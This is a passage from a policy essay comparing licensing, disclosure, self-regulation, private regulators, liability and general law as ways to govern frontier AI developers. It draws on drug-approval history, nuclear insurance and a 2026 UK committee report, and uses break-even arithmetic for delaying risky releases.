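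Altman later changed his position. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in May 2025 how harmful a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval would be, he said it would be disastrous. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted compulsory national rules, including some on when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. That summer's hacking incidents were good reasons to reconsider. But a legislator who simply adopted OpenAI's view would have written different laws in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

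### Entrants, open models, delay and politics

Licensing can protect established companies from new ones, less because of the fee than because of the wait for approval. Developer B from the earlier example takes in $60 million a year and spends $1.2 billion on research, so it needs about $95 million a month from investors. During a three-month wait, B would use up about $285 million with nothing new to sell. Developer A, with revenue of $20 billion, could keep selling its existing models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller applicants, and the FDA can waive its fee for a small company's first application, but neither measure shortens the wait. However, few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so licensing would probably deter fewer competitors than in an industry that is cheap to enter.

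Open-weight models fit badly into a licensing scheme because most licence conditions are useless once anyone can download the model. A regulator would have to refuse such releases above some level of danger or accept that it could not reverse an approval. When Jason Matheny called for licensing in 2023, he wanted to stop developers from freely sharing powerful models around the world. Dean Ball judged in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks at that time, but that this could change.

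Approval can also delay repairs. If every change needs permission, a developer that discovers a flaw in its safeguards may have to leave it unfixed until an official approves the change. Medicine regulators have largely solved this problem. An American drug maker can add a new safety warning to a label at once and seek approval afterwards, and an AI law could treat a stronger filter the same way. Delays to useful work are harder to avoid, including delays to research on making models safer, which Anderljung and colleagues worried that regulation might burden.

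Finally, a government can misuse the power to refuse licences. China has the closest thing to a working licence for AI models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should test a model with at least 2,000 questions and make sure that it refuses at least 95% of a separate set of questions it ought to refuse. The standard's list of dangers includes content that violates "core socialist values". A democratic legislature would write a different list, but whoever controlled it would still decide what people may ask a model.

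The Fable suspension complicates this objection because officials imposed it without a licensing law. A law with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would have protected Anthropic better. But such a law is safer only if it replaces officials' power to act without one, and a president could keep both.

### Who produces the evidence for a new medicine

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines. Pharmaceutical companies test their own products, but as TechRadar's article puts it, they don't usually get to decide privately whether they have tested them enough.

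An American company first tests a new drug on animals, then tells the FDA that it wants to try it on people. The FDA has 30 days to object. The company designs and pays for the human trials, usually after discussing the main ones with the agency, and submits the results. FDA reviewers receive data on individual patients, so they can redo the company's calculations, and inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran the trials. Before it can sell the drug, the company has to show through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that the drug works, and that its benefits justify its risks.

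The company therefore produces the evidence and the public body judges it. Reviewers can do this partly because they see the failed trials. Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA files on 74 trials of antidepressants with the medical journals in 2008:

| How the FDA judged the trial | Number of trials | What happened in the journals |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 appeared; 1 did not |
| Negative or doubtful | 36 | 3 appeared as such; 11 appeared as if positive; 22 did not appear |

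A doctor who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked successful. The FDA had all 74 trials and considered 51% of them positive. AI regulators could require developers to register each important safety test before running it, without adopting licensing. An official would then notice if six tests began and only three results arrived.

Congress also learned the danger of treating a regulator's silence as approval. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, considered the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each incomplete application restarted the 60-day period. By the time the company gave up, doctors in other countries had linked the drug to severe limb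 defects in thousands of babies. The United States escaped most of the harm because one reviewer persisted and the law gave her a way to extend the deadline. Some current American bills would put AI evaluators under similar deadlines.

The company had meanwhile handed out samples to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which needed no approval, and some of their patients had babies with the same defects. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and brought human trials under closer supervision. A law that covers only the public release of AI models has a similar gap, because it leaves out internal deployment and early access for chosen partners.

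Drug licensing is an imperfect guide for AI because a drug trial follows the people who take the drug, whereas a model's worst harms may depend on one criminal among millions of users, whom no trial will include. Nuclear power is a poor guide because its regulators could recruit people who had built reactors for the state, but an AI regulator has to hire most of its equivalent experts from the companies it would license. A speaker in a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026) noted that early nuclear innovation happened in government laboratories, while AI innovation is happening in private companies.

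### Schemes without a licence

Supporters of disclosure with penalties, the approach of California and New York, argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write approval criteria, and that disclosure is an easy way to gather information for a later law. But under this approach a developer can release a model it has learned very little about, as long as it is honest about that.

Under audited self-regulation, an industry sets its own standards and outsiders check them. The White House Accord is a loose version. American nuclear operators built a stronger one after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their institute, INPO, inspects plants and grades them in private, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. Operators cooperated because another accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for all of them. Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994)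 that the institute's influence also depended on backing from the official regulator. AI developers may share the fear that one disaster will hurt them all, but they compete directly for customers and staff, which most electricity companies of that time did not.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in 2019 and developed the idea in 2023. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete on price and method, and the government would measure their results and revoke the licences of those that failed. Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would produce better tools for supervising AI than a government department could. Both had worked with OpenAI by the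 time they first proposed the idea, so this alternative to a central regulator also came partly from people close to a developer.

Ball's 2025 version is voluntary. A developer could choose a private body, authorised by the government, to check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, though not from civil rights or consumer protection claims. Several such bodies would compete, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards. He thinks a centralised regulator would adapt too slowly, and estimates that any given AI ability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year.

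In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht criticised this approach and SB 813, the California bill that first included it. He argued that developers will join only if they fear lawsuits. Suppose a careful developer expects uncertain liability to cost it $100 million and private oversight to cost $30 million. It will join, but it will leave if legislators then clarify the law and its expected liability falls to $20 million. The scheme therefore gives its supporters a reason to keep liability law unclear.

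Leicht also pointed out that private regulators have no legal power to stop a reckless release. He compared them with the credit-rating agencies that approved risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. According to the official American inquiry, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006. The companies selling the securities had paid for the ratings. Leicht would still allow private governance alongside a stronger state, but fears that governments will stop building their own expertise if somebody else seems to be doing the work. That worry seems right, especially since a government must be able to judge models before it can judge their private regulators.

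### Making developers pay for harm

Liability lets people sue a developer after its model has hurt them. Supporters like it because the government doesn't have to predict every danger. A developer that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of.

The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a model might cause $50 billion in damage, and holding it back for a month would cost its developer $200 million and halve the risk. If the developer would have to pay the full $50 billion, waiting saves it money on average once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.8%. If it can pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, waiting saves it money only above 4%. Between those figures, the company gains on average by releasing the model immediately, but the expected loss to everyone else is larger than its gain.

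Victims may also be unable to prove their case. After a cyberattack, a hospital would have to show which model the criminals used, what it contributed and what the developer did wrong, even though the developer holds most of the records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and lets a court presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But it mainly compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a hospital chain could not use it to recover its own losses.

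Legislators could require developers to buy insurance. The insurer would be an outside expert with its own money at stake, and it could demand tests and charge careless companies more. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site. Above that, all operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Federal law limits their liability above that total.

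That limit would give an insurer little reason to pay for expensive tests. If a developer had a 0.8% yearly chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $400 million a year. An insurer covering only the first $500 million would expect to pay $4 million a year, so its premium would reflect only 1% of the expected loss. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base a price, and in late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

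Governments can also rely on general law. Fraud, hacking and dangerous products are already illegal, and the Californian lawsuit against OpenAI uses old laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Ball thinks that regulating uses is necessary but insufficient, and can easily become onerous because a rule for each use may burden thousands of ordinary businesses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the British version of this approach "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, also found that powerful developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often less able to find or prevent the danger.

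### What British MPs recommended

The United Kingdom has one of the world's best AI testing bodies but no law on frontier safety. Before recommending a change, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The developers said they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they used different safety thresholds and judged their own compliance, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

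The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concluded that no single approach was enough. It described five that might need to work together:

- Targeted laws and regulations would deal with known risks.
- A statutory duty would require developers to prevent harm.
- A digital rights framework would give people protections and remedies.
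- Criminal law would punish people who misuse models to do harm.
- International cooperation would include a convention on AI safety.

Each of these schemes would leave gaps if used alone. Targeted rules miss dangers that nobody has foreseen. A general duty covers those too, but developers won't know how much prevention is enough until a court or regulator tells them. People can use their digital rights only if they know that AI has affected them. British criminal law won't deter a hacker working for a hostile state. An international convention could apply in other countries, but usually takes years to negotiate.

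The committee also listed ten gaps in British safeguards. A licence could close about half of them without much help:

| Gap | Would a licence close it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | Only if ministers put one in the criteria |
| No legal power to access models | Yes, as a condition |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Yes, if somebody other than the developer repeats tests |
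| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Only if it covers training as well as release |
| No compulsory safety evidence before release | Yes |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Yes, as a condition |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Yes, through refusal or revocation |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Not if the developer publishes the weights abroad |
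| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's claims, pause risky training, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence, and important changes to a system would trigger a new assessment.

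This is a sensible division of labour. The institute could report bad news without deciding whether it justified shutting down a product, and voters would know whom to blame for a threshold that was too lax. Ministers drafting the bill would still have to decide whether a developer must wait for the regulator's approval or may release a model unless the regulator objects. The committee notes that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, so even a strict British law would control access to many models better than their development.

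On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee and so has a reason to see its influence, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the report had set out many of these principles. For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He hopes countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. The committee had warned that international talks must not delay safeguards at home.

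### The schemes compared

Real laws mix these schemes, but each has a different default when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous.

| Scheme | Who defines the danger | Who must prove what | If evidence is missing | Cost to new entrants | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Legislature and regulator | Developer proves that it meets the criteria | The model waits | High, mostly from waiting | Slow or political decisions; criteria that suit established firms |
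| Disclosure with penalties | Legislature in outline, developer in detail | State proves that the developer misled people or broke its duties | Release goes ahead | Low | Honest reports of weak tests |
| Audited self-regulation | Industry | Developer satisfies an auditor that it follows its own rules | Auditor notes a gap; release usually goes ahead | Moderate | Lenient auditors |
| Private regulators | Government sets goals, private bodies set details | Developer satisfies the regulator it has chosen | Developer may lose its regulator's approval or its liability shield | Moderate | Developers choose the most lenient regulator |
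| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers | Victim usually proves fault and cause | Victim usually loses | Low, but higher if insurance is compulsory | Damage exceeds what the company can pay |
| General law | Existing laws and courts | Prosecutor or victim proves a breach | Usually nothing happens | Lowest | Gaps between regulators; blame passes to users |

Licensing is the only scheme here that normally makes the developer bear the cost of missing evidence before release. If a safety test costs $5 million and each month of delay costs $200 million, a developer that needs the result for its licence will run the test quickly. Under a disclosure law, the same $5 million test may bring only bad publicity, so a developer might prefer not to know the result. But licensing gives the developer no reason to look for evidence that the licensing criteria don't mention.

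### How much risk justifies a delay

Let p be the chance that releasing a model now leads to a disaster, H the damage, r the share of the expected damage that holding the model would avert, and D the cost of the delay. Holding the release saves p × H × r on average, so it pays when

p × H × r > D.

If the damage would be $50 billion, holding would avert half of it, and the delay would cost $200 million, then p has to exceed $200 million ÷ $25 billion, or 0.8%.

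The break-even chance changes a good deal with the other figures:

| Case | H | r | D | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $50 billion | 0.5 | $200 million | 0.8% |
| Developer can withdraw the model soon after release | $50 billion | 0.2 | $200 million | 2% |
| Open weights, which nobody can withdraw | $50 billion | 0.8 | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Smaller disaster | $10 billion | 0.5 | $200 million | 4% |
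| More expensive delay | $50 billion | 0.5 | $1 billion | 4% |

Delaying a release prevents less damage when the developer could withdraw the model later, so the same evidence can justify delaying an open-weight release and allowing a closed one. The formula is incomplete because it converts 20,000 deaths into a sum of money and includes only the average outcome, though a government might pay extra to avoid a disaster from which the country could not recover.

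A low break-even figure doesn't justify delaying every release. Suppose there are 25 releases in a year, one with a 10% chance of causing the disaster and the others with a 0.1% chance each. Holding all 25 would cost $5 billion and avert about $3.1 billion in expected damage, a net loss. Holding only the riskiest one would cost $200 million and avert $2.5 billion. Most of the value of approval therefore comes from identifying the riskiest model, which depends on evidence.

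Much of that evidence comes from the developer. Suppose officials estimate a 20% chance that the model can carry out a devastating cyberattack, a 10% chance that a capable criminal tries to use it for one, and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives p = 0.8%, the break-even chance in the starting case. The developer has run most of the tests behind the estimates for the model's abilities and its safeguards, while police and intelligence agencies may know more about the criminals. If the developer reports that the safeguards would fail only 20% of the time, p falls to 0.4%, which is too low to justify waiting.

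The developer also knows most about r. Holding a model for a month averts more harm if engineers can fix the problem in that time, and less if thieves could steal the model or staff keep using it. Officials may know better whether a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, in which case waiting would avert little harm. Anderljung and colleagues similarly argue that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk beyond what people could do without it. Even D is largely the developer's estimate, and a company that wants to release has a strong incentive to make it large.

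Under any of these schemes, overseers depend on information from the developer. A licensing official reads the developer's application, an auditor its logs, an insurer its answers to a questionnaire and a court its internal emails. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* reported that OpenAI told MPs it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment". The decision may have been excellent, but OpenAI had chosen the standard, interpreted the results and announced the conclusion. If it had decided to release the model, the MPs would have struggled to tell whether that was wrong.

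Public testers can reduce this dependence by running their own attacks on the model and its safeguards. In the example above, the decision would change if an independent test raised the safeguards' estimated failure rate from 20% back to 40%. Governments therefore benefit from paying for such tests under any scheme, though licensing gives officials more leverage to demand the access they need.

### Who writes the criteria

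Licensing should reduce developers' influence in one important way, by requiring them to persuade an official before they release a model. The official can ask for another test and wait, as Kelsey did, and the company can't end the discussion by ignoring the request. Where no licence is required, a developer that withholds evidence can usually release its model anyway.

Somebody still has to write the criteria for a licence, and a company can gain much more by influencing them than by influencing the headings of a disclosure report. Suppose a criterion keeps a rival's model off the market for six months, and that model would have taken 5% of Developer A's $20 billion in yearly revenue. A keeps $500 million in revenue, more than 280 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. If the same wording appeared in a disclosure law, the rival might have to add a chapter to its report, and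 A would gain almost nothing.

A criterion can sound reasonable and still serve the interests of the developer proposing it. A rule that a developer must always be able to withdraw its model would address a real danger, but it would also ban every open-weight competitor. A rule that exempts models with public weights, because researchers can inspect them, would favour open-weight developers. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that open and closed developers were each seeking regulation that would benefit them, and recommended that the government guard against capture. Because both sides have commercial motives, officials can't settle the dispute on that basis.

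Developers are already supplying possible criteria, such as the jailbreak scale Anthropic is drafting with its partners and the rules Dario Amodei proposed in November. A licensing body that opened next year with few experts of its own would probably start with documents like these, and could then legally require other developers to follow one company's practices.

Medicine regulators also involve companies in this work. Since 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States have written technical guidelines for drug testing together, through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Companies contribute to the drafts, but only the regulators adopt the final text. This works because the regulators employ people who can tell a scientific objection from a commercial one, and because university scientists and doctors understand drug trials well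 enough to take part. Far fewer people outside AI companies have the equivalent expertise, so a licensing law would need to pay for some of them before its criteria took effect.
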